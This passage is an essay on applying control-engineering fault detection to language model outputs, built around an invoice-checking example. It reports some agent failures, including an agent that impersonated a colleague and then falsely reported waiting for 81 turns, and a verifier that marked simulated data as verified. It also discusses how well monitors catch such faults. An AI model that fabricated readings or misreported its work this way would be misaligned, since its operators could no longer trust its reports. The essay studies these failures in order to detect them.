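# Checking language model outputs with fault detection methods from control engineering

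## How engineers detect faulty sensors, and what changes when the sensor is a language model

Fault detection and isolation is a branch of control engineering for detecting when part of a machine or plant has stopped behaving as it should, and finding out which part. Much of the work concerns sensors, which turn a physical quantity such as temperature or pressure into a number that a controller can use. The controller acts on whatever number it gets, so a wrong one can do damage before anyone looks at it. Software that acts on the output of a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, which answers a prompt with more text) is in a similar position. For example, a program might use a figure that the model has read from a document.

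### Sensors, faults and residuals

Suppose three thermometers that normally agree to within half a degree hang side by side in a room and show 20.1, 19.9 and 23.0 °C. The first two differ by 0.2 °C, but the third differs from them by 2.9 and 3.1 °C. These larger differences indicate a fault, most likely in the third thermometer, because both involve it.

Engineers call such differences residuals. Chow (1980), in *A Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, describes residuals as the differences between sensor readings and the readings expected in normal operation. In a voting scheme with several similar sensors, these are the differences between pairs of readings. A residual is near zero when nothing is faulty, but rarely exactly zero, because instruments are noisy. Engineers therefore have to choose a threshold (half a degree here) and accept some false alarms and some missed faults.

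The usual definition of a fault comes from a set of terms suggested in 1994 by a committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control. *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes* (Nyberg and Frisk, 2020) gives it as an unpermitted deviation of a system property from its acceptable or usual behaviour. Chow uses "failure" for roughly the same thing, but it helps to distinguish the cause, the wrong reading and the harm. If the third thermometer has drifted, the drift is the fault and the 23.0 on its display is an error. If the heating then stays off and the pipes freeze, that is the failure.

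Replication means taking the same measurement several times, and it is called hardware redundancy when it requires buying more sensors. Two thermometers are enough for detection, which means establishing that something is wrong. If one reads 20.1 and the other 23.0, however, an engineer can't tell which is faulty. A third thermometer allows isolation, which means identifying the faulty one, but only if most of the thermometers are working correctly. If two of them hang over the same radiator, their wrong readings will outnumber the correct one.

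A simpler check, which Nyberg and Frisk describe as the traditional method, is to set a normal range for each sensor separately and raise an alarm when a value leaves it. This would have missed the bad thermometer, because 23.0 °C is an ordinary room temperature.

Extra sensors cost money, take up space and add weight, and some things can't be duplicated at all. The alternative is analytical redundancy, which means checking a reading against what other quantities and known relations imply. Nyberg and Frisk define analytical redundancy as having at least two different ways to determine a variable $x$ from the observations $z$ alone, $x = f_1(z)$ and $x = f_2(z)$, where the two expressions are not algebraically equivalent. In their example, a car engine has one sensor that measures the air flowing in and two others that measure the pressure in the inlet manifold and the engine speed. A stored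 table gives the air flow that this pressure and speed should produce. If the measured and calculated flows differ by much, there is a fault, which could be in any of the three sensors or could be a leak. In this simple version, the engine computer can therefore detect a fault but not isolate it.

The method's reliability depends on how accurate the underlying relation is. Chow compares two relations between an aircraft's velocity and its acceleration. The first, that acceleration is the rate of change of velocity, holds exactly. The second gives acceleration as a function of velocity through the aerodynamic forces, but engineers know that function only from experiment, and it can be rather inaccurate. When the aerodynamic model is off, a check built on the second relation may raise alarms about sensors that are working, while a check built on the first stays reliable.

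After detecting a fault, the system can switch to a spare, carry on with an estimate in place of the faulty reading, or shut down for repair. Beard (1971), in *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, pointed out that a spare is often a poor use of hardware. Three gyroscopes at right angles measure the rotation of a body. A fourth mounted parallel to one of them can replace only that one, whereas a fourth mounted at a slant to all three can make up for the loss of any one of them, though this takes more computation.

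Beard's thesis is one of the works that founded the field. It introduced detection filters, which compare a system with a mathematical model of it and produce error signals that show where a failure is. The first research reports on diagnosis from explicit models appeared at this time, when on-line computing power became available. Chemical plants and aerospace were among the first applications. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (November 1975) covered methods ranging from special-purpose filters to statistical tests. The methods have since become routine, and Nyberg and Frisk write that diagnosis can take up more than half of the software in a car's engine management system. The definition of a fault has also widened, and *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026) includes stealthy manipulation by an adversary among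 the sources of faults.

Beard's thesis covers failures in sensors and in the devices that apply control forces, but it assumes "a completely reliable data processing capability". That assumption cannot be carried over to a language model, which processes data and is also the part being checked. The program that compares the model's outputs with something else therefore has to be separate and more dependable, and ideally it should do only arithmetic.

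### Who has treated model outputs as measurements

The idea of calling a language model a sensor is no longer new, but people mean rather different things by it. Abak (2026), in *Phionyx*, presents a software layer that sits between a model and an application and treats the model's outputs as "noisy sensor measurements rather than direct decisions". The measurement equation is

$$M(t) = f_{\text{LLM}}(I, S(t)) + N(t)$$

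where $M$ is the output, $I$ the input, $S$ the stored state of the system and $N$ the noise. A fixed sequence of 46 processing steps then turns $M$ into control signals. Abak ran the pipeline 100 times and found no variation at all in those signals.

That result is about repeatability, not whether the output was right, because the equation has no true value and no term for a fault. For a thermometer, an engineer would write the reading as the true temperature plus an offset plus noise, and a fault would show up in the offset. In Phionyx, the first term is whatever the model tends to produce from its input, and $N$ is the random variation around that. If a model misreads a smudged 1,200 as 12,000 every time, the noise is zero and the measurement looks perfect. The pipeline does include steps with names like "trust evaluation" and "knowledge boundary", so Abak has not ignored wrong outputs,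 but the sensor equation contains nothing those steps could compare an output with.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, do write down an error term. In the arrangement they favour, the model is a slow supervisor. Every few seconds or minutes it sets parameters such as targets, limits and gains, and a conventional controller does the fast work in between. They split each parameter vector into an ideal value and an error,

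$$\theta = \theta^* + \delta, \qquad P(\lVert\delta\rVert > \varepsilon) \le \beta(\varepsilon),$$

so that $\beta$ bounds the probability of an error larger than $\varepsilon$. If the controller's output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in its parameters, an error $\delta$ shifts that output by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert$. To take an invented case, let the model set a room's target temperature to 22 °C when 20 would have been ideal, and let the heater's power change by at most 5% per degree. Then the mistake moves the heater by at most 10%, and an engineer can ask whether the system tolerates that.

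Du and Chan liken a hallucination, a plausible but wrong output, to a corrupted measurement that the system accepts, whereas a lost message leaves a visible gap. The comparison seems right, and it explains why these errors need a detector. But Du and Chan use the error term to work out how much undetected error a control loop can absorb. That calculation requires $\beta$, and they report that related surveys find no bound on model error. They call their stability argument a design template rather than a theorem.

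### When a confident sensor is worse than none

Neither proposal includes a measurement of what happens when a system relies on a bad reading derived from language. *Language as a Sensor* (Naveen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one from robotics. A person tells a robot "I left my backpack on the table", but the robot's map, made on an earlier visit, does not contain the backpack. Software turns the sentence and the map into a probability distribution over positions, which the robot combines with data from its camera.

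Combining sources in this way gives more weight to those that report less uncertainty. Suppose the good thermometer reads 20.0 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the bad one reads 23.0 °C. The standard rule weights each reading by the inverse of its variance. If the bad thermometer reports a realistic standard deviation of 3 °C, the combined estimate is 20.1 °C, close to the good reading. If it reports 0.1 °C, the combined estimate is 22.9 °C, and the good thermometer has almost no effect.

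Naveen and colleagues compared four ways of producing the distribution. In the first three, a general-purpose model (GPT-5.2) supplied both the positions and the spread around them. It did this in a single step in one method, for one candidate object at a time in another, and for one candidate at a time with a picture of the floor plan in the third. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 only listed the objects the speaker might mean, and a smaller network trained for this task supplied position and spread. All four used the same recorded camera data.

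They scored the results by information gain, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the robot gives the true location and the probability a uniform guess would give it. A score of zero is no better than guessing. In the table, a "miss" is a run that ended with a negative score, and a "success" is a run that ended with a significant share of the probability on the true location.

| Source of the language estimate | Information gain, target seen by camera (44 runs) | Successes | Misses | Information gain, target never seen (10 runs) |
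|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, camera only | −0.60 | 0% | 79.5% | −5.20 |
| GPT-5.2, single step | −6.22 | 22.7% | 52.3% | −1.15 |
| GPT-5.2, per candidate | −1.85 | 36.4% | 38.6% | −2.93 |
| GPT-5.2, per candidate with picture | −2.26 | 9.1% | 50.0% | −4.89 |
| Trained network | +3.77 | 52.3% | 4.5% | +1.65 |

In the 44 runs where the camera saw the target at some point, all three GPT-5.2 variants scored below the camera alone. A gain of −6.22 means the true location got, on a typical run, about one five-hundredth of the probability that blind guessing would have given it. The cause was overconfidence, which Naveen and colleagues measured with a statistic that averages 3 when the stated spreads match the actual errors and rises when they are too narrow. Even when GPT-5.2 working per candidate was told which object the speaker meant, the statistic averaged 72 on familiar scenes and 172 on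 new ones, compared with 1.83 and 3.42 for the trained network. A narrow distribution in the wrong place removes nearly all probability from the right place, and later camera images could not restore it.

The paper's conclusion that the system would have been "strictly better off ignoring language entirely" is a little too strong. Every GPT-5.2 variant succeeded more often than the camera alone, which never succeeded. In the ten runs where the camera never saw the target, all three variants also had higher information gain than the camera alone. The gap between −1.85 and −0.60 is within the uncertainty that the paper reports for the two figures. The language estimates made the outcomes more extreme, with more runs ending well and some ending with near certainty in the wrong location. Information gain heavily penalizes the second kind, which is probably appropriate for a system that acts without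 supervision.

Naveen and colleagues tried the obvious repair, which is to widen the stated spreads by a fixed factor. Factors fitted on held-out data brought the statistic down from 72 to about 4.2 on familiar scenes, but only to between 8 and 10 on new ones, and they made the estimates far too cautious on ambiguous sentences. Most of the model's errors were modest and a few were enormous, so no single factor suits both. A thermometer has a tolerance listed on its data sheet, but it is not clear that a general-purpose language model can have a tolerance that still holds when the task changes.

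The paper's proposed future work includes watching for persistent disagreement between the language estimate and the camera, so that the robot can reinterpret the sentence or ask the person. The disagreement would serve as a residual, and an alarm would be triggered if it persisted. Engineers use fault detection to decide whether to use a source at all, before they decide how much weight to give it when combining sources.

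### Readings and proposals

The error in an estimate of a backpack's position can be measured in metres because the backpack has a true position, but many model outputs, such as ratings of danger, have no true value to compare against. Amani, Behesthi and Akhavian (2025), in *Bootstrapped LLM Semantics for Context-Aware Path Planning*, also call a language model a "stochastic semantic sensor". They describe a work site to the model, ask it 16 times to rate the danger of each kind of obstacle from 0 to 1, and feed a cautious summary of the answers to a robot's route planner. The robot's behaviour does change sensibly with the description. When the site was described as very busy, the robot took a path of length 88.1 and stayed at least 7.5 from every obstacle, compared with a path of length 71.0 and a closest distance of 4.3 when the site was described as empty.

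A danger rating of 0.72 for the crane can't be said to be off by 0.1 unless someone defines the rating as something measurable, such as the frequency of collisions, and then counts them. Otherwise there is no true value to compare it with. The 16 answers show how much the model varies but not how far it is from the truth. In effect, the rating is a suggestion about how far to stay from the crane.

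Engineers therefore need to sort a model's outputs into readings and proposals before checking them. A reading states something that has a true answer, such as an amount or a diagnosis, while a proposal suggests an action. Only a reading can have a residual in the sense used for a thermometer. For a proposal, engineers can check whether it is admissible, meaning that it is in the set of actions someone has permitted in advance.

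A reading and a proposal often arrive in one message. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) describes a traffic-light controller in which the language model returns a structured record with a recommended action, a duration, a diagnosis of the congestion and a few other fields. The diagnosis is a reading that queue lengths could contradict, while the action and its duration are proposals. If the record has the wrong format, the controller discards it and uses the action suggested by a conventional prediction network. A safety filter checks every recommended action before the lights change, even though the model has already filled in a "safety check result" in the record.

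Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, makes this kind of test more formal with runtime verification, in which a separate monitor checks a program's behavior against written rules while it runs. The monitor needs no access to the model's reasoning. This method works very well for proposals, but it gives less information than a residual. For example, a 40-second green light would pass any reasonable safety rule even if 25 seconds would have been better. Du and Chan's equation obscures this difference because it assumes an ideal value $\theta^*$ for outputs that are mostly proposals. One can define such a value as the minimum of a cost function, which is sometimes sensible, but the check is then only as good as the cost function.

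*Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) recommends separating the information available at a decision from the rule that picks the action. Many current systems combine the two in a single model call. Separating them makes the model's readings visible, so another program can check them. If a model reads an invoice and orders the payment in one step, there may be no intermediate figure to test.

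### An invoice

A company uses a model to handle supplier invoices. The model reads three amounts from each document: the net amount, the tax and the total. The company's own database holds the purchase order, with the net amount that buyer and supplier agreed on beforehand. A payment of the total follows if nothing stops it. For one particular invoice the correct figures are these:

| Quantity | Source | True value |
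|---|---|---|
| Net amount | model, from the invoice | 1,000 |
| Tax (20%) | model, from the invoice | 200 |
| Total | model, from the invoice | 1,200 |
| Agreed net amount | purchase order | 1,000 |

The three amounts from the invoice are readings. "Pay this supplier 1,200 now" is a proposal, and whether it is admissible depends on factors such as spending limits and who has approved the supplier.

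Suppose the model returns a total of 12,000. The company may well pay other invoices of that size, so a limit check could let it through, as it would have passed the bad thermometer. The model also gives no spread for the number, and the payment program treats it as exact, which is an extreme case of overconfidence. But the four figures are related, which helps the company. The tax and total follow from the net amount, and the net amount should match an order that the model had no part in writing.

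## Saying what counts as a fault in a model's output

A fault is a departure from specified behaviour, so the company has to write a specification before it can look for faults. For invoices, the specification can be short. The model should return the net amount, the tax, the total and the supplier's bank account number exactly as the invoice shows them, each in its own field, and leave a field empty if the invoice lacks that item. Returning a total of 12,000 when the invoice shows 1,200 is a fault, and so is returning a paragraph of text instead of a number.

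### The sensor equation

Control engineers write a sensor's reading as

$$y = h(x) + v + f$$

where $x$ is the true quantity, $h$ is the function that turns it into a reading when the sensor works properly, $v$ is noise and $f$ is the fault, which is zero in a healthy sensor. If the room is at 20.0 °C and the bad thermometer shows 23.0, the reading might consist of $h(x) = 20.0$, noise of 0.1 and a fault of 2.9. Engineers only ever see the sum. They have to work out from $y$, and from whatever else they know, whether $f$ is zero.

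The common fault types differ mostly in how $f$ changes over time. A bias is a constant offset, and drift is an offset that slowly grows. A stuck sensor repeats one value however $x$ changes. A spike is large and brief. Excess noise scatters the readings much more than usual, and a dropout leaves no reading. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, separates fail-stop faults, where the sensor shuts down, from the rest, where it keeps producing wrong data.

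Each type has a rough counterpart in language models:

| Sensor fault | Closest model behaviour | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A misconception that many models share, such as taking "amount due" for the invoice total even when it includes last month's unpaid balance | Good on repeats of one input, poor across inputs |
| Drift | Answers that get worse as a conversation grows longer | Fair, but a new conversation resets it |
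| Drift | A silent model update | Poor, because the change is sudden |
| Stuck value | Looping, or returning the previous invoice's total again | Good |
| Spike | A one-off fabricated figure | Poor, because the figure usually looks ordinary |
| Excess noise | Different answers to the same question on different tries | Good |
| Dropout | A refusal, an empty reply or a broken format | Good, if the software treats it as missing |

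Some evidence supports the decline over long conversations. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model's later accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong answers into its earlier output. It also cites figures for GPT-4 editing code, where 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. The second comparison is weaker evidence, since failed edits are probably more common on difficult tasks. A silent update is closer to a bias that begins on a particular day. *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, would call it a step rather than a ramp or an intermittent fault.

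Looping closely resembles a stuck sensor, because in both cases something stays constant when it should change. Wang and colleagues describe an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools) that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a file was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Monitoring software can often catch loops. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested a monitor that had learned from healthy runs what an agent's steps normally look like. Across nine sets of runs with real tools, it caught between 48% and 100% of loops.

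The same monitor did badly at detecting fabrication. In one example Dubey plots, an agent invents a number and the monitor's score stays flat. An engineer recognizes a spike by its size, but a tax amount that a model makes up will usually be believable. A fabrication can also outlast a spike, because the agent may store the number and reuse it.

Dropouts ought to be the easiest faults to handle, and in Dubey's tests a check for an empty or unfinished last step caught all seven runs that had stopped silently. But surrounding software can replace a missing output with a wrong one. Wang and colleagues searched 58 published runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, and found that the model provider's content filter had crashed the directing agent in 26 of them. In 25 of those, the program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.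 Similarly, a payment system might fill an empty total with zero or with the last value it read.

### Testing the equation's assumptions

The equation assumes that engineers know $h$, which describes what a working source should return. They don't need to write down how a model gets from a scanned page to a number, which nobody can do. For an invoice total, $h$ copies the printed figure. Specifying which figure to copy is harder, because an invoice with a discount for early payment has two defensible totals. Unless the specification defines which one is correct, no one can say whether the model made an error. For a request such as "summarize this contract", there are many good outputs and no usable $h$.

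The plus signs also make sense only if readings are quantities. A bank account number is written in digits, but the difference between two account numbers is meaningless. One wrong digit is as bad as ten, since either way the money doesn't reach the supplier. For such readings, it matters only whether $f$ is zero, not how large it is.

Engineers usually assume that noise averages out to zero. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), for instance, simulates sensor noise with a normal distribution centered on zero. Averaging many such readings brings the result closer to the truth. But suppose a language model reads a smudged 1,200 as 12,000 on eight tries out of ten and reads it correctly on the other two. The average is 9,840 and the most common answer is 12,000. More tries would make the company more confident in a wrong figure.

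In *False Fixed Points*, Okutomi (2025) measured how sensitive the internal states of three openly available models were to small disturbances, and found no systematic difference between confidently wrong and confidently correct answers. This is some evidence against the idea that confident errors can be detected because small disturbances affect them more than correct answers. The evidence is limited, since it comes from only three models and concerns their internal states rather than repeated answers.

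Fault detection also normally starts from a healthy state. Gaikwad accordingly defines a fault as a change that shifts some measure of behaviour, such as the share of refusals, away from its baseline. A companion draft, *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026), requires testers to measure the baseline for at least 300 seconds before introducing any fault, and treats a shift of less than two standard deviations as indistinguishable from ordinary variation. This is reasonable for the drafts' purpose of testing monitoring software with deliberately introduced faults. But if a model has misread 3% of invoices since its first day, those errors are part of the baseline, so the definition doesn't count them as a fault.

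The baseline is also specific to one set-up. Dubey calibrated a monitor on one small model and used it on another that was doing matched tasks with the same tools. The monitor raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs and was close to chance at ranking failed runs above healthy ones (0.527, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). After recalibration on the second model, the ranking score rose to 0.885.

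The last assumption is that faults persist long enough for someone to notice a pattern. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) explicitly covers only permanent faults that leave a continuing trace. The car industry's safety standard ISO 26262, as summarized in the CCAM Taxonomy's *Fault* (2025), also considers intermittent and transient faults. A model's misreading is hard to classify as permanent, intermittent or transient. The model may read the smudged invoice as 12,000 on nearly every attempt but read the next supplier's invoice correctly. Someone checking the day's payments in order would see a single odd value and take it for a transient fault, although it would return nearly every time the model read that page.

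### Faults in time and faults by input

The main difference between a model and a worn sensor is that the model's faults depend on its input, not on time. A thermometer that drifts was accurate once, so its fault is a function of time, $f(t)$. A model that can't read a certain kind of invoice couldn't read it on its first day either, so its fault is a function of the input, $f(d)$, where $d$ is the document.

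Some sensor faults depend on what the sensor is measuring. *Efficient Sensor Fault Detection Using Group Testing* (2015) simulates four types of fault: spikes, drift of the mean, excess noise and non-linearity. Only non-linearity depends on the measured signal, and it typically appears when the measurement leaves the range the sensor can handle. A thermometer's data sheet gives that range as an interval. Nobody has a comparable description of the documents a language model can handle, and a model may handle one invoice but fail on another that looks similar to a clerk.

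Software is a closer comparison. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling-industry glossary page, reproduces the definitions in the technical report ISO/TR 12489. Random failures come from causes such as wear and occur unpredictably, though their rate may be predictable. Systematic failures occur whenever certain conditions are met. The report's example is a software bug, which is present from the start and causes a failure when input data activate it. Repairs that leave the design unchanged usually don't help. With a language model, chance also plays a part, because the same input may activate the fault on, for example, eight tries out of ten.

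The company can look for these faults before it pays any invoices by running the model on documents whose figures it already knows. Testing a new thermometer, by contrast, reveals little about how it will have worn in five years. The model's error rate depends on which documents arrive. Suppose it misreads 1% of typed invoices and 20% of handwritten ones. If 5% of invoices are handwritten, the overall error rate is about 2%. If a new supplier raises that share to 30%, the rate becomes 6.7%, even though the model has not changed. A second copy of the model would have the same faults, and a different model may share many of them if some documents are hard for every model.

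### A fault in the classical sense

Deployed models can also develop faults at a particular moment, usually because of the computers and software that run them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults in its Claude models, each with a known start date.

The first fault began on August 5, 2025, when Anthropic's systems started sending some Sonnet 4 requests, initially 0.8% of them, to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. The second fault was a configuration error on August 25 that caused some servers to occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic reversed the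 configuration error on September 2 and deployed a fix for the first fault on September 4.

These two cases fit the sensor equation well. Each had a healthy state before the fault began, and undoing the change removed the fault. Even so, Anthropic did not open its investigation until late August. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and early complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback.

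The third fault is a mixture, an old design error that became active on a particular date and looked random to users. The compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips, contained an error that sometimes made the model discard the most probable next word. A workaround had hidden the error since December 2024. In late August, Anthropic removed the workaround, believing that it had solved the underlying problem. The error then appeared only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

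### Where faults enter in 95 failed agent runs

The runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, in their study from November 2026, contain mostly faults of the other sort. They took 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from two public collections. Most of the tasks were questions that required looking things up, and 88 of the runs came from just two systems, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. For each run, a separate instance of Claude read the whole record and filled in a form with 38 fields. The main rule was to find the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure and to assign it to one of seven kinds:

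| Kind of fault | Meaning | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | A wrong choice despite adequate information | 40 |
| Fabrication | An agent asserted something it had never observed | 25 |
| Integration | An agent misread or dropped something in its input | 10 |
| Coordination | A fault in a handoff between agents | 8 |
| Interface | A fault in a tool or its connection | 7 |
| Specification | The task description was itself defective | 4 |
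| Environment | A fault in an outside system | 1 |

Fabrication and integration faults produce wrong readings in the sense used for the invoice, and together they account for 35 of the 95 runs. Decision faults mostly concern proposals, so a residual would not apply to them directly.

Most faults entered while agents were carrying out a step (34 runs) or planning (24). In the 88 runs from the larger collection, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the wrong output typically appeared much later. People had already marked the decisive mistake in each of these 88 runs, and Claude chose the same step in 40, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Choosing an earlier step doesn't necessarily mean Claude disagreed with them, because a plan can contain a wrong assumption for some time before anyone acts on it.

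In 68 of the 95 runs, information contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed. Agents acted on it in 7 runs. In 41, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged some deviation in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a new plan or another attempt, but none fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

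Claude judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. The assumption that there is an earlier healthy state to return to does not hold for those 56 runs.

The sample contains only failed runs, which makes the finding that no response worked less damning. A run in which an agent noticed an error and fully corrected it would often have succeeded and so been left out. In most of the 11 runs where Claude chose a later step than the human annotators, the agents had repaired the mistake the humans marked, and a different fault caused the failure. Successful runs may also contain contradicting information, so the 68 failed runs that contain it can't be used to estimate how many false alarms a check based on such contradictions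 would raise. No human has checked Claude's coding yet, and Wang and colleagues expect that a check would change some of the assigned kinds.

### What MAST classifies

A better-known scheme is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which lists 14 ways in which groups of agents fail, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. Examples include "step repetition" and "premature termination". *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* (Isermann and Ballé, 1997) defines a symptom as a change of an observable quantity from normal behaviour. Most of MAST's entries are closer to symptoms in this sense than to faults.

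Wang and colleagues also assigned MAST labels to their runs, and their results show that one label can cover several different faults. They labelled 44 runs "Incorrect verification", but the underlying fault was a wrong decision in 16 of them, a fabrication in another 16, a corrupted handoff in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a defective task description in 2. A check that traces every figure to its source might stop the fabrications, but it would not help when the verifier is working on the wrong task. An engineer can use MAST to count how often something goes wrong, but needs to know the underlying fault to choose what to compare an output with.

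MAST also omits some faults that matter to a company paying invoices. According to Wang and colleagues' comparison, none of its 14 entries covers the hardware and software that run the model, so Anthropic's three bugs fit none of them. Nor does any entry cover recovering from effects outside the system, such as a payment that has already gone out. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts failures into 65 types and reports that 63% of the failures its researchers collected from the software site GitHub fall into types with no MAST equivalent. That figure depends on how the researchers matched the two lists. When they inspected 50 of the failures individually, they judged 39 to be outside MAST, compared with 33 under the matching, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50.

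### A fault list for the invoice

The company can write its own list for the payment system. The correct figures are still a net amount of 1,000, tax of 200 and a total of 1,200.

| Fault | What the payment program receives | Closest sensor fault | If the model reads the invoice again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread digits | Total of 12,000 | Spike | Probably the same, if the print is smudged |
| Old balance included | Total of 1,500 | Bias | The same |
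| Invented figure | Tax of 240, where the scan is illegible | Spike | May differ |
| Previous invoice repeated | All figures from the last document | Stuck value | Probably correct in a new conversation |
| Wrong page | 2,000, 400 and 2,400, from a second invoice in the same file | None | Probably the same |
| Wrong bank account | The account number of another company named on the page | None | Probably the same |
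| No usable reply | A refusal, an empty field or text in place of a number | Dropout | May differ |
| Serving bug | Occasional errors in any field, starting on a particular day | Bias or excess noise | Depends on which server answers |

The two faults without a sensor equivalent are among the most troublesome. Figures from the wrong page are genuine, correctly read and of a normal size, and only their origin is wrong. Dubey's monitor caught at most 20% of the cases in which an agent received the wrong document, and in some sets of runs it caught none. A wrong account number may still be valid, and the account number is the field a fraudster has most reason to change. All three amounts can be right while the money goes to the wrong company, so the program has to compare the account number with something other than the amounts.

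## Finding relations that correct outputs must satisfy

The four amounts in the invoice example all depend on one unknown, the true net amount. Control engineers use this kind of redundancy to check readings without knowing the true value. The relations here are linear, and the standard technique for linear relations is the parity method, which dates from the 1970s.

### The parity method

The engineer starts by writing every reading as a known multiple of the unknown quantity, plus a fault:

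$$y = Hx + f$$

On the invoice, $x$ is the true net amount, $y$ lists the readings and $H$ lists the multiples:

$$y = \begin{pmatrix} \text{net} \\ \text{tax} \\ \text{total} \\ \text{order} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.2 \\ 1.2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sensor equation normally includes noise as well, but copying printed figures produces no natural scatter, so the example leaves it out.

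Next, the engineer looks for a matrix $V$ with $VH = 0$. Each row of $V$ is a consistency relation. Here the rows stand for net + tax − total, tax − 0.2 × net, and order − net:

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -0.2 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The condition $VH = 0$ means that correct figures satisfy every relation. For the top row, for example, 1 + 0.2 − 1.2 = 0. Multiplying the readings by $V$ gives the residuals:

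$$r = Vy = VHx + Vf = Vf$$

The program calculates $r$ from the readings alone. The true amount cancels out, so $r$ depends only on the fault and is zero for any correctly read invoice, whatever its amount.

Suppose the model misreads the total as 1,260. That is only 5% too high, so a limit check would not notice. But 1,000 + 200 − 1,260 = −60, while the other two residuals stay at zero. The same calculation works for other faults on the company's list:

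| What happened | Net, tax, total, order | Net + tax − total | Tax − 0.2 × net | Order − net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 1,000, 200, 1,200, 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total misread | 1,000, 200, 1,260, 1,000 | −60 | 0 | 0 |
| Old balance included | 1,000, 200, 1,500, 1,000 | −300 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax invented | 1,000, 240, 1,200, 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong page | 2,000, 400, 2,400, 1,000 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |
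| Wrong bank account | 1,000, 200, 1,200, 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Different faults disturb different residuals, which also helps in finding the wrong reading.

The number of independent relations equals the number of readings minus the number of unknowns, which is 4 − 1 = 3 here. A check that the total is 1.2 times the net amount would be redundant, because it follows from the relations for the sum and the tax rate.

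A relation can also fail even when the model reads every figure correctly. If a supplier sells something taxed at 5%, the tax residual will be far from zero. If the supplier delivers half the order and bills for half, order − net will be 500. The sum is the safest of the three relations, since it holds whatever the tax rate and however much the supplier delivered.

If the company can't rely on the 20% rate, the tax becomes a second unknown and only two relations remain, net + tax − total and order − net. An error that raises the tax and the total by the same amount would then go undetected. Each assumption the company adds gives it another relation to check, but causes false alarms if the assumption doesn't always hold.

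### Errors that leave every residual at zero

If the error is a multiple of $H$, so that $f = Hc$ for some number $c$, then $Vf = VHc = 0$ and the check detects nothing. With $c = 1{,}000$, the readings become 2,000, 400, 2,400 and 2,000. These form a consistent invoice for twice the amount, so no calculation on these four numbers can reveal the error. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) covers the general case, in which a system changes over time. An error is then undetectable if a healthy system could also have produced the resulting signals.

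This is a minor concern with ordinary sensors unless somebody causes it deliberately, because separate faults in four instruments would have to match the proportions in $H$ exactly. It is a greater concern with a language model, which writes all three amounts in one reply and bases each figure partly on what it has already written. If the net amount is smudged, the model might read it as 1,900 and then calculate a tax of 380 and a total of 2,280 instead of reading them. The three amounts would then agree with one another, and only the purchase order would reveal the error. Telling the model to make sure that the figures add up could make this kind of error more common. It would be safer to ask for each amount in a separate call that doesn't show the model its other answers.

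The purchase order is a useful check only if the payment program finds it independently of the model. The obvious way to find it is by the order number printed on the invoice, but the model reads that number too. A model that takes its figures from the wrong page will probably take the order number from that page as well. The database then returns 2,000, all the residuals are zero, and the company pays a genuine invoice that it may have already paid. The program should therefore look up the order another way, such as by a reference that the supplier enters when uploading the document.

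Repeated readings have the same weakness. If the company asks the model for the total three times, $H = (1, 1, 1)$ and the relations are the differences between answers. If the model misreads a smudged total the same way each time, every reading has the same error. These errors together form a multiple of $H$, so every difference is zero.

The bank account number appears in none of the relations, so a wrong number doesn't change the residuals. It needs its own relation. International account numbers contain check digits, which expose a single misread digit, but another company's valid number passes that test. Comparing the number with the one on file for the supplier catches both errors.

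### Satellite navigation

Aviation has used this method for decades to check readings before anyone relies on them. A satellite navigation receiver measures its distance from several satellites and solves for four unknowns: its three coordinates and its clock error. With more than four satellites, the receiver can also test whether the measurements agree, a check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM).

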